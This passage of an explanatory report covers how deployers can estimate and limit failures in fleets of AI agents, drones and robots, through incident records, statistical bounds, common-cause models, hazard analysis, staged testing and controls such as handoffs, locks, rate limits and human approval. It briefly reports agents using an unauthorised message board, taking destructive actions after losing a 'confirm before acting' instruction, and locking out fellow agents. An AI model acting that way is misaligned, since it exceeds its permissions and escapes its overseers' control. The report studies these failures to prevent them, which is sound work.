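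The drones would also be close enough to destroy one another. The model's forces tend to keep neighbours about 2 units apart, and in the battle of 40 against 40 the weapons' range setting was also 2. At that distance, a weapon destroys its target at about 32% of its maximum rate. Since each drone fires at the nearest enemy, one that mistook its neighbours for enemies would often fire at them first.

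Clark and colleagues stress that their formulas describe simulated battles and still need testing against real drones. Their estimate that 83 drones are enough also assumes that none of them mistakes another for an attacker. Friendly fire would be straightforward to add to the model by giving each drone some chance of labelling a neighbour as an enemy, then comparing drones that label separately with drones that share their labels.

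## Estimating the risk

A deployer could start estimating how often its agents will harm it by calculating their past failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the exposure, such as the hours the agents ran or the number of jobs they did. Public incident records list some of the failures but contain almost no data on exposure.

### What incident records can supply

Suppose one company reports five failures by its agents and another reports two. If the first ran its agents for a million hours and the second for 10,000, the second company's agents failed 40 times as often per hour. The first company looks worse if only the failures are counted.

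These records include only failures that become public, so they also favour visible ones such as stalled taxis. A database with fifty vehicle failures and two purchasing failures would therefore be weak evidence that vehicles fail more often. Near misses, such as a drone boat stalling and the others steering around it, are even less likely to be reported. This is a serious gap because near misses probably outnumber accidents and would give an earlier warning.

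The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI failures and uses AI to label them. It calls an event an incident if harm occurred and a hazard if harm could plausibly occur. *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing*, an entry in the monitor, classifies the collision of the drone boats as an incident because it damaged them. The entry gives the industry, the type of harm and the AI system's task, but not the number of boats, their hours at sea or how often they passed each other safely. It also covers a second accident, in which a support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, so counting entries would undercount accidents.

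The monitor classifies OECD's *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* as a hazard because the underlying article describes dangers found in testing but no actual harm. A search for incidents alone would miss it, although it is directly about agents interacting. Neither entry has a label for failures among several agents or for whether one organisation ran them all.

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, is somewhat better for this purpose. It names the alleged developer and deployer of each system, so a reader can look for cases with a single deployer. One of its classification schemes, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also has a field for whether more than one independently operating AI system was involved. But that scheme covers only part of the collection, and the field doesn't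 distinguish systems with the same deployer, such as two driverless taxis from one company, from systems with different deployers, such as two rival trading programs.

Deployers can use both databases to learn how agents fail, and therefore what to test. To estimate a failure rate, they need their own logs that include the hours the agents ran, the number of handoffs and every intervention by a person or a software check.

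### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a fleet completes n test jobs without a failure. If each job fails with probability p and the jobs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean jobs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance.

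If agents complete n jobs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 such jobs the bound is 0.3%, so a company whose agents do 10,000 jobs a day could still have 30 failures a day. To support a claim of at most one failure in 100,000 jobs, the company would need 300,000 jobs without a failure. If one of the n jobs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

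The rule also assumes that the test jobs are a fair sample of the real work. A thousand runs without a failure on easy jobs do not show that the failure rate on hard ones is low.

A thousand runs of identical agents in one setting mostly repeat the same trial, so they shouldn't be counted as a thousand independent ones. Suppose a model misreads dates that give the day before the month. All thousand runs will pass if every test invoice comes from an American supplier, which writes the month first, but nearly all will fail if every invoice comes from a British supplier. In both cases, the runs mostly test whether the model can handle one supplier's invoices.

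Testing agents in more settings usually improves the estimate more than repeating runs in the same settings. Suppose a company runs 50 agents on invoices from each of 20 randomly chosen suppliers and sees no failures. If whether an agent fails depends only on the supplier, the 1,000 runs count as only 20 independent trials. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the share of suppliers that cause failures is then 14%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give. With one supplier, the bound is 95%, which tells the company almost nothing. Real agents also make random slips, which repeated runs can reveal, so the runs are usually worth somewhere between 20 and 1,000 independent trials.

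### Three checkers and a common cause

As in the invoice approvals, extra checkers help less when a common cause makes them miss the same errors. Suppose three agents check each payment, and each misses 1% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss one error in a million (0.01³). If a tenth of each agent's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as an ambiguous instruction, they all miss about one error in a thousand (0.1 × 0.01).

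This calculation uses the beta-factor model, which engineers developed in the 1970s to estimate common-cause failures in nuclear plants. Beta (β) is the share of each unit's failures that come from a common cause. If each of n units fails with probability p, the chance that they all fail together is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

With three checkers, the second term adds less than one in a million, so cutting β from a tenth to a twentieth would halve the number of errors that get past all three. Giving one checker a different source of information might reduce β by that much.

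The model assumes that a common cause always disables every unit and that all other failures are independent. It overestimates the risk if most common causes affect only some of the units. The hardest part is estimating β. For industrial safety equipment, engineers often use values of up to about 10%, based on long experience with similar parts. There is no comparable record for language-model agents. Copies of one language model that work from the same instructions probably have a much higher β than the 10% in the example.

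### How many agents a hundred agents are worth

Some questions concern the average across a fleet, such as what share of jobs will fail tomorrow. Averaging over more agents reduces the uncertainty, but less so if their results are correlated. If each agent's result has variance σ², the average of n independent results has variance σ²/n. With correlation r between each pair, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number of independent agents, meaning the number whose average would be equally uncertain, is therefore

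n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.2, 100 agents count as about 4.8 independent agents, and 1,000 count as 4.98. No fleet with this correlation, however large, could count as more than 5. For the three forecasting models discussed earlier, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.77, the effective number is 1.2.

The formula assumes that all agents are equally variable and every pair is equally correlated. It also describes only the uncertainty of an average, not the chance of a fleet-wide failure. For example, here are two ways for 100 agents to fail, both with a 1% daily failure rate for each agent and a pairwise correlation of about 0.2:

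- On one day in 500, a common cause makes all 100 fail. On every other day, each fails independently with a probability of 0.8%.
- On about one day in 21, conditions are bad and each agent has a 21% chance of failing. On other days none fails.

The first fleet loses all 100 agents about once every 16 months. The second loses about 21 agents at a time and will almost never lose all of them. A deployer that measured only the failure rate and the correlation couldn't tell which fleet it had.

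### Two fleets with the same average

The average number of failures can be just as misleading. Suppose two companies run fleets of 1,000 cars each. In fleet A, one car stops every day. In fleet B, all 1,000 stop on one day in 1,000, and none stops on any other day. Each company has ten recovery crews, and a crew needs half an hour per car.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars that stop each day | 1 | 1 |
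| Most likely number of stops in a year | 365 | 0 |
| Time to recover all the stopped cars | Half an hour | 50 hours |
| Average car-hours lost each day | 0.5 | 25 |

Fleet B loses about 50 times as many car-hours because most of its cars have to wait for a crew. The table doesn't include the blocked roads or the risk to a company's permit, which would make B look even worse.

Yet B will probably look safer in a trial. It has a 69% chance (0.999³⁶⁵) of going a year without a stop, while A will have about 365. If B's engineers treated their 365,000 clean car-days as independent trials, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one stop in 120,000 car-days, when the true rate is one in 1,000. If they counted the 365 days as the trials, they would get a much weaker but correct bound of 0.8% a day.

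This comparison assumes that B's cars always stop together, that its bad days are independent and that its crews can move freely. Real fleets have both everyday failures and rare mass failures, as Waymo's and Baidu's did, so a deployer should estimate the two separately. A year of ordinary operation provides plenty of data on everyday failures and usually very little on mass failures.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

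Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared errors by having different people write the same program. In N-version programming, separate teams work from one specification, their programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. Estimates of the benefit often assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

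Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After the programs passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million more inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

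Voting still helped. According to the published counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, a 19-fold improvement on the average single program, which failed on about 700. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to use three programs but would have badly underestimated how often they would fail.

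Programmers who never speak to each other can still write programs whose failures are correlated, because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had worked out the theory a year earlier. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each program fails only on a random half of them. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.5% (0.02 × 0.5²), which is 50 times the 0.01% that independence predicts. Using different programmers prevents copied mistakes but doesn't make the hard inputs any easier.

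Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and his colleagues objected that the students in the experiment hadn't followed the method's strict development rules and that the programs had undergone too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested one assumption and had never concluded that the method was useless. The objections have some merit, since more careful teams might well have made fewer common errors. But an engineer who claims that programs fail independently needs evidence for it, and these results show that separate authorship isn't enough. A larger experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which Knight and others published in 1991, also found more joint failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

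The 1986 experiment makes it implausible to start by assuming that agents running on the same model fail independently, because they differ from each other far less than the experiment's 27 student programmers did. It can't give a value for β or r for today's agents, because it used students and a small program.

### Four methods on one small fleet

Statistics are of little use for failures that nobody has seen yet, so engineers also search for hazards directly. For example, a warehouse might have ten robot carts, an agent that assigns them jobs and one human supervisor. All the carts depend on one Wi-Fi network, and a cart that loses contact stops where it is. The deployer wants to know whether the fleet could hurt someone or halt the deployer's business.

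**Simulation.** Engineers build a computer model of the aisles, carts and orders, then run it for perhaps 10,000 simulated shifts and count the collisions and jams. They can easily test rare conditions and try different numbers of carts. But they can find only what they have built into the model. Suppose they give each cart its own 1% chance of losing contact at any moment. The chance that all ten lose contact together is then 1 in 10²⁰, so the simulation will never include it. In the real warehouse, unplugging the router would cut off all ten at once. The swarm simulation in which drones couldn't hit their own side had a similar gap.

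**Fault injection** means deliberately breaking something, in a simulation or in the warehouse itself, to see what happens. Engineers might switch off the router, delay messages by 30 seconds or give one cart last month's map. If they switched off the router, they would see at once that ten carts can block the fire exit. The method measures how likely harm is once a fault has occurred, so the deployer still has to find out how often the fault occurs. If the network fails once in 200 shifts and the carts block the exit in 30% of those failures, they will block it about once in 670 shifts. Engineers can inject only the faults they think of, and there are soon too many combinations to try. Twenty possible faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

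In **failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)**, engineers list each part, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. They often score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

| Part | Failure | Effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart's Wi-Fi link | Drops out | Cart stops and others drive around it | 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 |
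| Job agent | Sends two carts to one shelf | One cart waits | 2 × 6 × 3 = 36 |
| Cart's map | Is out of date | Cart hits a shelf | 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 |

The table is quick to make and catches many ordinary faults, but it considers one failure at a time and assumes that everything else works. A lost link therefore gets a low score, because the other nine carts can drive around the stopped one. Multiplying the scores is also crude, since a fatal failure that scores 10 × 2 × 2 ranks equal to a nuisance that scores 2 × 5 × 4. Reid and colleagues define a failure mode as the mechanism by which a system can fail, and risk as also depending on the failure's probability and severity, for which the scores are only rough proxies.

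Leveson later developed **system-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** to find accidents in which no part breaks. Engineers first list the losses they want to avoid, such as an injury. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part and what information comes back to the controller. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or end it too early or too late. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise.

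In the warehouse, the supervisor has a button that stops every cart. Failing to press it is dangerous when someone has fallen in an aisle, but pressing it during a fire is also dangerous because stopped carts may block the exit. FMEA would probably miss the second hazard because every part would be working correctly. But STPA doesn't produce probabilities, and it can miss hazards that involve anything left out of the diagram. Engineers who drew only the intended channels between OpenAI's agents would have left out the unauthorised message board.

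Using all four methods helps because each can supply something another lacks. STPA might identify the fire scenario, fault injection could show how often the carts would block the exit, and simulation could compare different layouts. But if the engineers base all four on the same incomplete diagram, all four can miss the same hazard.

### What simulated tests of AI agents miss

Testing language-model agents adds another difficulty, because a simulated office or warehouse has to be realistic enough for them to behave as they would at work. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 tests of agents' safety. Most put agents in a closed environment with limited powers, and the environment's realism affected how safe the agents appeared. The tests also focus more on outside dangers, such as a hostile user, than on dangers that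 arise within the agents, which is the wrong emphasis for a deployer worried about accidents.

Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of these tests to see whether the tests ranked the models' safety similarly. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which is consistent with no real agreement. Some disagreement is reasonable, since the tests measured different dangers and a model can resist one better than another. But a deployer can't treat a high rank on one test as a sign that a model is safe in general.

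A simulated failure rate can be too high as well as too low, because some simulated failures may not be real ones. Li and colleagues cite ToolEmu, a 2024 test in which a language model imitates the tools an agent uses. Its developers found that 68.8% of the failures it identified were real-world risks, so nearly a third may have been products of the imitation.

Short tests also miss failures that develop slowly. When a long job fills an agent's working memory, the software around it often replaces earlier messages with a summary. Li and colleagues point out that the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and they cite real cases in which agents then took destructive actions. This can happen without an attacker. If the software first shortens the memory after five hours, a thousand one-hour tests would never reach that point, and the rule of three would give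 a reassuringly low bound that applies only to one-hour jobs.

### Testing in stages

Since no single method is reliable, Reid and colleagues recommended in 2025 that deployers test in stages, each with slightly more potential for harm than the last. At each stage the deployer combines simulations with data from actual use, compares the agents with a suitable baseline, and has people try to make them fail. Deployers should become more confident when different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion.

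The warehouse could apply this advice as follows:

1. Run the fleet in simulation, including failures of the whole network.
2. Let the job agent make decisions that nobody carries out, and compare them with those of the human staff.
3. Run two carts in one closed aisle with no people nearby.
4. Run all ten in the empty warehouse and switch off the router.
5. Open the warehouse to staff for a few hours a day, then for full shifts.

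A failure rate means little until it is compared with that of human staff. If people on forklifts block the exit once a month, carts that block it once a year may be an improvement. They may not be if they all block it during a fire, when people need it to escape.

The deployer should write down a predicted failure rate before each stage. If the simulation predicts one jam in 100 shifts and the real carts jam five times in the first 20 shifts, the simulation seriously underestimates jams. Engineers need to fix it before they rely on its estimates of rarer events.

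Two carts can't form a ten-cart jam, so a successful small pilot in stage 3 is weak evidence about stage 5. Stage 4 tests the full number of carts while they can do little damage. A company that runs 30,000 agents can't always rehearse at full size, so it may have to estimate from a smaller group how failures grow. That is risky if the fleet depends on a service that works until demand reaches a limit, as OpenAI's internal service did in July 2026.

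The list of failures to test also goes out of date. In July 2025, Reid and colleagues concentrated on agents' unreliability because they thought most of the risk to organisations then came from agents' limitations. A year later, OpenAI's agents caused trouble largely through their capabilities. Reid and colleagues had warned readers to watch for this change as models became more capable.

### What 272 experts believed

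When there are too few failures to count, a deployer might turn to expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts rated 24 risks, but each rated severity only for the risks in which they claimed expertise. Of the 272, 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks.

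According to MIT FutureTech, one of the groups behind the study, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, based on how likely a risk was to cause each level between 2025 and 2030. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

The experts didn't rate multi-agent risks among the five most severe. They gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Only five risks stayed above 10% with those precautions, and multi-agent risk wasn't one of them, so the panel's estimate for it was between 5% and 10%.

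That is a high figure for something that has never happened, but it covers much more than accidents within one fleet. The study's definition includes conflict and collusion between agents, as well as new security weaknesses, regardless of who owns the agents. The catastrophic level is also far above the losses deployers have suffered so far. On the study's scale, Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million would count as severe, and the two deaths in the Tornado as substantial.

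Saeri and colleagues write that the values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The estimates of 5 to 10% over five years rest on judgment because there is no record of many such periods with AI agents in which to count catastrophes. The experts were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. Earlier forecasting studies found that specialists often give much higher probabilities of extreme events than skilled general forecasters do.

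The experts' written comments show that they understood the category differently. One thought multi-agent systems mainly make other risks worse. Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of agents it could no longer switch off. After reading the other comments, a third raised their rating of education's vulnerability to multi-agent risks from "minimally" to "highly". The arguments they read may have been good, but no new failure had occurred between the two ratings.

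Agreement among the experts is also weaker evidence than agreement among 109 independent experts would be, because they read many of the same papers and saw each other's answers. The true correlation between their errors is unknown, but if it were 0.2, the 109 experts would count as about 4.8 independent ones, the same as the 100 agents earlier.

A deployer can reasonably use these ratings to decide which kinds of hazard deserve attention. It shouldn't multiply its own possible losses by 5 or 10%, because the experts were judging all agents worldwide over five years and knew nothing about the deployer's own.

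## Controls and what they cost

Each safeguard costs money or adds delay, and many can cause new failures. But a deployer can choose freely among them because it controls every agent in its fleet. In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues list several dozen controls for such deployers. They recommend most of them because each addresses a known cause of failure, but they cite few tests of how much any of them helps. Some of the safeguards discussed here, such as version checks and expiring locks, come from software engineering and have a long record with conventional programs but not with language models.

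### Handoffs with required fields

Much miscoordination begins when one agent leaves out a detail and the next agent guesses it. In a structured handoff, the sender fills in a form with fixed fields, and software can check that the form is complete before work continues. In the flight-booking example, the form would include the departure airport and the class of travel. The chatbot has neither, so it leaves both fields empty. The booking agent then holds off buying a ticket and asks the chatbot to get the missing details from the contractor.

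Reid and colleagues rate structured handoffs between agents among the most valuable technical investments a deployer can make. They quote GitHub's engineers, who blamed unreliable handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability". In Barrak's tests, structured handoffs made agents much more accurate, which supports this view.

A form can only check what its designer thought to include. If an agent misreads 40 boxes as 40 parts, it can enter "40" in the quantity field and the form will accept it. A separate field for the unit would make this mistake less likely. Required fields can also lead an agent to invent a value, since an empty field holds up its work. It is better to let the agent enter "unknown" and have the receiving agent ask about it. Each question takes time, so a deployer might require only the fields where a wrong guess would do serious harm.

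Complete forms don't show whether the finished work is what the user wanted, so the deployer also needs a final check against the original task. In Barrak's sequence of planner, executor and critic, a flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In the parts example, a final checker would compare the order for 2,000 parts with the stock record and the instruction to keep a month's supply. The check is most useful just before the company commits its money. If the original instruction was something like "improve the website", the check helps little because the checker has nothing definite to compare the work with.

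Labels on shared files can also help, by recording who created each file and on what evidence. The agents in the AI Village could then have easily told the empty file from a real contact list, if they had read the label and given it some weight.

### Locks and version checks

A deployer can stop agents from overwriting each other's work by giving each file one owner, the only agent allowed to change it. Other agents send change requests to the owner. This works well until the owner fails or gets too many requests, and it doesn't ensure that separately owned files are compatible.

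An agent can own a file temporarily by taking a lock on it and releasing the lock after editing. If the agent crashes before releasing the lock, no other agent can edit the file, so the lock should expire, perhaps after ten minutes. A good expiry time is hard to choose for language-model agents, since one edit may take a minute and the next fifteen. If a lock expires while its holder is still working, another agent can take the lock, and both will edit the file. Engineers can keep the first agent from overwriting the second's work by numbering the locks in order. Once the second agent has written to the file under lock 32, the storage system rejects any write under lock 31.

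In coding tests by Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, agents that took turns succeeded far more often on clashing tasks, but they took longer. This is some evidence for exclusive access.

A version check lets agents work at the same time and catches the conflict when they save. Each record has a version number, and an agent that changes the record has to state which version it read. Here, a sales agent and a returns agent both update the number of pumps in stock:

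1. The record shows 100 pumps at version 7, and both agents read it.
2. The returns agent adds 20 returned pumps and writes 120, stating version 7. The database accepts this and moves the record to version 8.
3. The sales agent has sold 30 pumps. It writes 70, also stating version 7.
4. The database compares version 7 with version 8 and rejects the write.
5. The sales agent reads the record again, subtracts 30 from 120 and writes 90, stating version 8. The database accepts this.

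Without the check, the record would show 70 pumps and omit the 20 returned ones. The database has to compare the versions and write the new number in one uninterrupted action. Amazon's slow enactor also checked whether its plan was current, but only once, before it started work.

Version checks replace silent errors with repeated work. In the earlier example of an agent that reasons for two minutes while ten others keep changing the record, only 14% of its attempts to save would succeed, so it would need about seven attempts, or 15 minutes. For a simple count, the agent can send the change instead of the new total. "Subtract 30" is correct whatever the current number is, as long as the database rejects any change that would take the count below zero. Version checks don't catch incompatible edits that two agents make to different files.

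### A coordinator as a single point of failure

A coordinator that assigns all the work can catch some conflicts before they cause harm. If it receives one order to rewrite a backend in Go and another to rewrite it in Rust, it can ask a person to choose. Coordination uses extra tokens, and tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that this is worthwhile mainly when the work divides naturally.

A fleet with a single coordinator depends on that one agent. If the coordinator misreads a task, it may pass the misreading to every other agent, so that they all make the same error. Results can also arrive faster than the coordinator can check them. If each check takes 30 seconds, it can handle two results a minute. Twenty agents that each finish a job every 20 minutes produce one result a minute, but a hundred produce five, and the queue grows by three a minute.

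A standby coordinator can take over if the main one crashes. However, if the connection between them breaks, the standby may take over while the original is still giving orders. Numbering the orders reduces this danger, because agents can ignore any order numbered lower than the latest they have received. The deployer could also divide the fleet among several coordinators. Losing one would then stop only part of the fleet, but nobody would be watching for conflicts between the parts.

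### Slowing down agents that act alike

When agents separately make the same mistake, coordination doesn't help much, so the aim of controls is to keep them from all acting on it at once.

A limit on request rates prevents floods like the one Anthropic's agents caused in the job-queue experiment. But a limit on each agent becomes useless as the fleet grows. In the earlier example, a thousand agents each making one request a second would use all 1,000 units of the system's capacity just for checking requests. The deployer therefore also needs a limit on the fleet's total, and should apply it before requests reach the system so that the system doesn't spend capacity rejecting them. A tight limit can leave an urgent job waiting behind trivial ones unless the deployer sets priorities.

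Random delays help when a service comes back after an outage. If 600 agents all retry in the same second and the service can handle 20 requests a second, they may bring it down again. If each agent waits a random time of up to a minute, about 10 requests arrive each second and the average wait is 30 seconds. An ordinary random-number program should choose the delay, because copies of one model might all choose the same number, just as they picked the same branch name.

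Releasing a change to a small part of the fleet first limits the damage if the change is faulty, but it delays the full release. If 1,000 agents each do 50 jobs a day and new instructions ruin one job in 1,000, giving the instructions to every agent would ruin about 50 jobs on the first day. Giving them to only ten agents for the first six days would ruin about three jobs in that time, with a 95% chance that the deployer sees at least one failure before the full release.

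A staged release can't reveal a fault that appears only at full scale, or one with a delayed trigger, like the data that crashed Microsoft's servers after passing every health check. Old and new versions also run side by side during the release, so engineers have to check that the two can safely handle the same messages. Knight Capital's loss began with such a mix, seven updated servers and one old one.

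### Different models for work and review

A reviewer that runs on a different model from the worker may catch errors that a copy of the worker would repeat. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to find out which agents share a base model, training data or prompts, and to consider varying these, particularly where one model judges another's work. Few deployers could do this without good records. New US military software guidance, in force since 8 September 2026, requires teams to list the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

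Different models can make the same errors, partly because their developers train them on much of the same public text with similar methods. Agents running on different models may also receive the same ambiguous instruction or the same faulty document. In the AI Village, belief in an invented contact list spread among the agents even though they came from several companies. Giving the reviewer a different source of information may therefore help more than giving it a different model.

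A second model is worth its cost if the extra errors it catches would have cost more. If 1,000 errors a month reach the reviewer, and a different model catches 70% of them instead of 60%, it stops 100 more. If a second supplier and the testing its model needs add $5,000 a month, the change isn't worthwhile at $30 an error, where it saves $3,000, but clearly is at $500 an error, where it saves $50,000.

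Agents that discuss a question before voting need further precautions. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the other agents' first answers, varying the order in which agents contribute, and adding an agent that argues against the majority. These steps reduce copying but not the errors that agents make separately. An agent told to disagree may also argue the group out of a correct answer.

### Staff for the worst hour

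A deployer can avoid a shortage of human helpers, like the one Waymo had in the San Francisco blackout, by limiting its fleet to the number of cars its staff could help in the worst hour it plans for. If each car needs help three times in that hour and an assistant can answer 30 requests, each assistant can serve ten cars, so a staff of 50 limits the fleet to 500.

Since most of the 50 would be idle on a normal day, the deployer could give them other work that they can drop in an emergency, or pay some staff to be on call. But staff who need an hour to log in won't prevent a queue that grows in minutes. The staff also shouldn't all depend on the electricity or network whose failure would cause the surge.

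### Identities and a register of work

Agents that can't tell who made a change may mistake a fellow agent for an intruder. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent a persistent identity linked to a named person responsible for it. An identity for each model or type of agent isn't enough, because two copies of one model may be doing conflicting jobs. Each agent can sign its changes with a cryptographic key, which lets others verify who made them. The necessary standards already exist. If several agents share one account, neither people nor other agents can tell them apart.

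A missing signature is weak evidence of an intruder, because a legitimate agent's key might have expired. The Tornado's silence was similarly weak evidence of an enemy missile. The safest response is usually to refuse the unsigned change and alert a person, without locking anyone out.

A register of current work would also tell agents why a change was made. Before changing the backend, an agent would look up who else is working on it and what their orders are. The agents in Anthropic's experiment would then have discovered that their orders conflicted before writing any code, and the people who gave the orders could have resolved the conflict. No published trial appears to show how many lockouts this would prevent, and an agent may still harm others that it recognises as colleagues.

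The register is useful only while it is accurate, so entries should expire, as locks do. Otherwise, agents will keep avoiding files that a crashed agent claimed last week. A detailed register can also spread confidential information. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Mireshghallah and others that found leakage rates of roughly 40% when models summarised meetings between several parties, despite explicit privacy instructions. An entry usually needs no more detail than "the payments team's agent is editing the refund code until 3 pm".

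### Confirmation from a second kind of sensor

Machines that identify physical objects can compare two kinds of evidence, such as radar and infrared images. In the earlier air-defence example, a radar computer flags 99% of 10 hostile tracks and 1% of 990 friendly ones. An infrared camera added to this system flags 95% of hostile tracks and 2% of friendly ones, and its errors are assumed to be independent of the radar computer's.

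| Rule for firing | Friendly tracks attacked | Hostile tracks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Radar and camera must agree | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Either is enough | 29.5 | 0.005 |

Requiring agreement cuts attacks on friendly aircraft by a factor of 50 but lets through six times as many hostile aircraft. That is a good tradeoff when nearly everything in the air is friendly, but possibly a terrible one during a heavy missile attack. A driverless car, by contrast, should usually brake if either sensor detects an obstacle, since an unnecessary stop tends to do less harm than a collision.

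Requiring a camera to confirm a radar target has less benefit if both sensors fail in the same conditions. It has no benefit if the software uses a poor camera image as a reason to trust the radar, so the software has to treat the target as unconfirmed when the camera can't see it.

### Human approval for irreversible acts

A reviewer can catch a mistake before an agent deletes an account or sends a payment, but requiring approval for every action quickly overwhelms the reviewers. Together, 1,000 agents that each take 20 actions an hour take 20,000. If a careful review takes three minutes, checking them all would require 1,000 reviewers on duty, while checking 1% would require ten.

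Reid and colleagues suggest, roughly, that software can apply fixed rules to low-risk actions that are easy to undo, while people review actions that are irreversible, high-impact or new, or that affect outsiders. The Pentagon's software guidance similarly requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

Ten reviewers who can together handle 200 requests an hour will fall behind if a fault triples the load to 600. The queue then grows by 400 an hour, which gives reviewers a strong incentive to approve requests without looking, so the deployer may lose the protection of review just when the fleet is behaving strangely. People who see many correct requests in a row also tend to stop checking. The deployer should therefore set a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow or pause less important agents until the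 reviewers catch up or more arrive.

The deployer can measure how well reviewers catch bad requests by inserting some that it knows are wrong. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted requests, they have missed a quarter. The test has to run at normal workload, because reviewers with plenty of time would do better, and the system must never carry out a planted request that someone approves. Reid and colleagues also recommend reserving some decisions for people, which maintains the skills they need to judge the rest.

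### The Pentagon's rules on unintended engagements

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies some of these safeguards to weapons. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump ordered an update by early September 2026, so the version of 25 January 2023 may no longer be the latest.

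The 2023 version defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target. This covers friendly fire, although the definition doesn't mention it. The main requirements are as follows:

- A weapon has to complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it has to break off the attack or get further input from an operator.
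- The controls have to show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. They also have to show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Testing has to be realistic and include an analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour. After a change, testers have to confirm that critical safety features still work.
- Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before it enters service, unless an exemption applies.

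The rule about controls addresses the cause of the second Patriot shootdown, in which an operator switched a battery to ready without realising that it would fire by itself. The limits on time and area would have done less to protect the Tornado, because it was in the airspace the battery was defending and the battery fired within a minute.

The exemptions from senior approval are broad. They include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if the weapons target equipment and not people. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably qualify, though the rules on design and testing would still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews for urgent military need.

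The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve each attack and leaves room for a weapon that selects its own targets once activated. It also calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and states that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It sets no maximum rate of unintended engagements, so a commander can't tell from the directive alone whether one wrong attack in a million tracks would be acceptable.

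Before a weapon enters service, its developers must also show they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This ability is useful after a mistake like the one involving the Tornado, but a rushed update could put a new fault into every weapon at once. The requirement to retest changes reduces that risk but delays the correction.

As warfare gets faster, the delay from waiting for human approval becomes a greater disadvantage. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and raises the possibility that future wars will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The Tornado's loss suggests that the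 time available to decide matters as much as a person's presence, since the crew that fired on it did approve the launch.

### Limits that work whatever the cause

Some safeguards reduce damage even if the deployer has misjudged how its agents will fail. Narrow permissions are probably the most valuable of these, because an agent without permission to delete accounts can't delete them by mistake, whatever causes the mistake.

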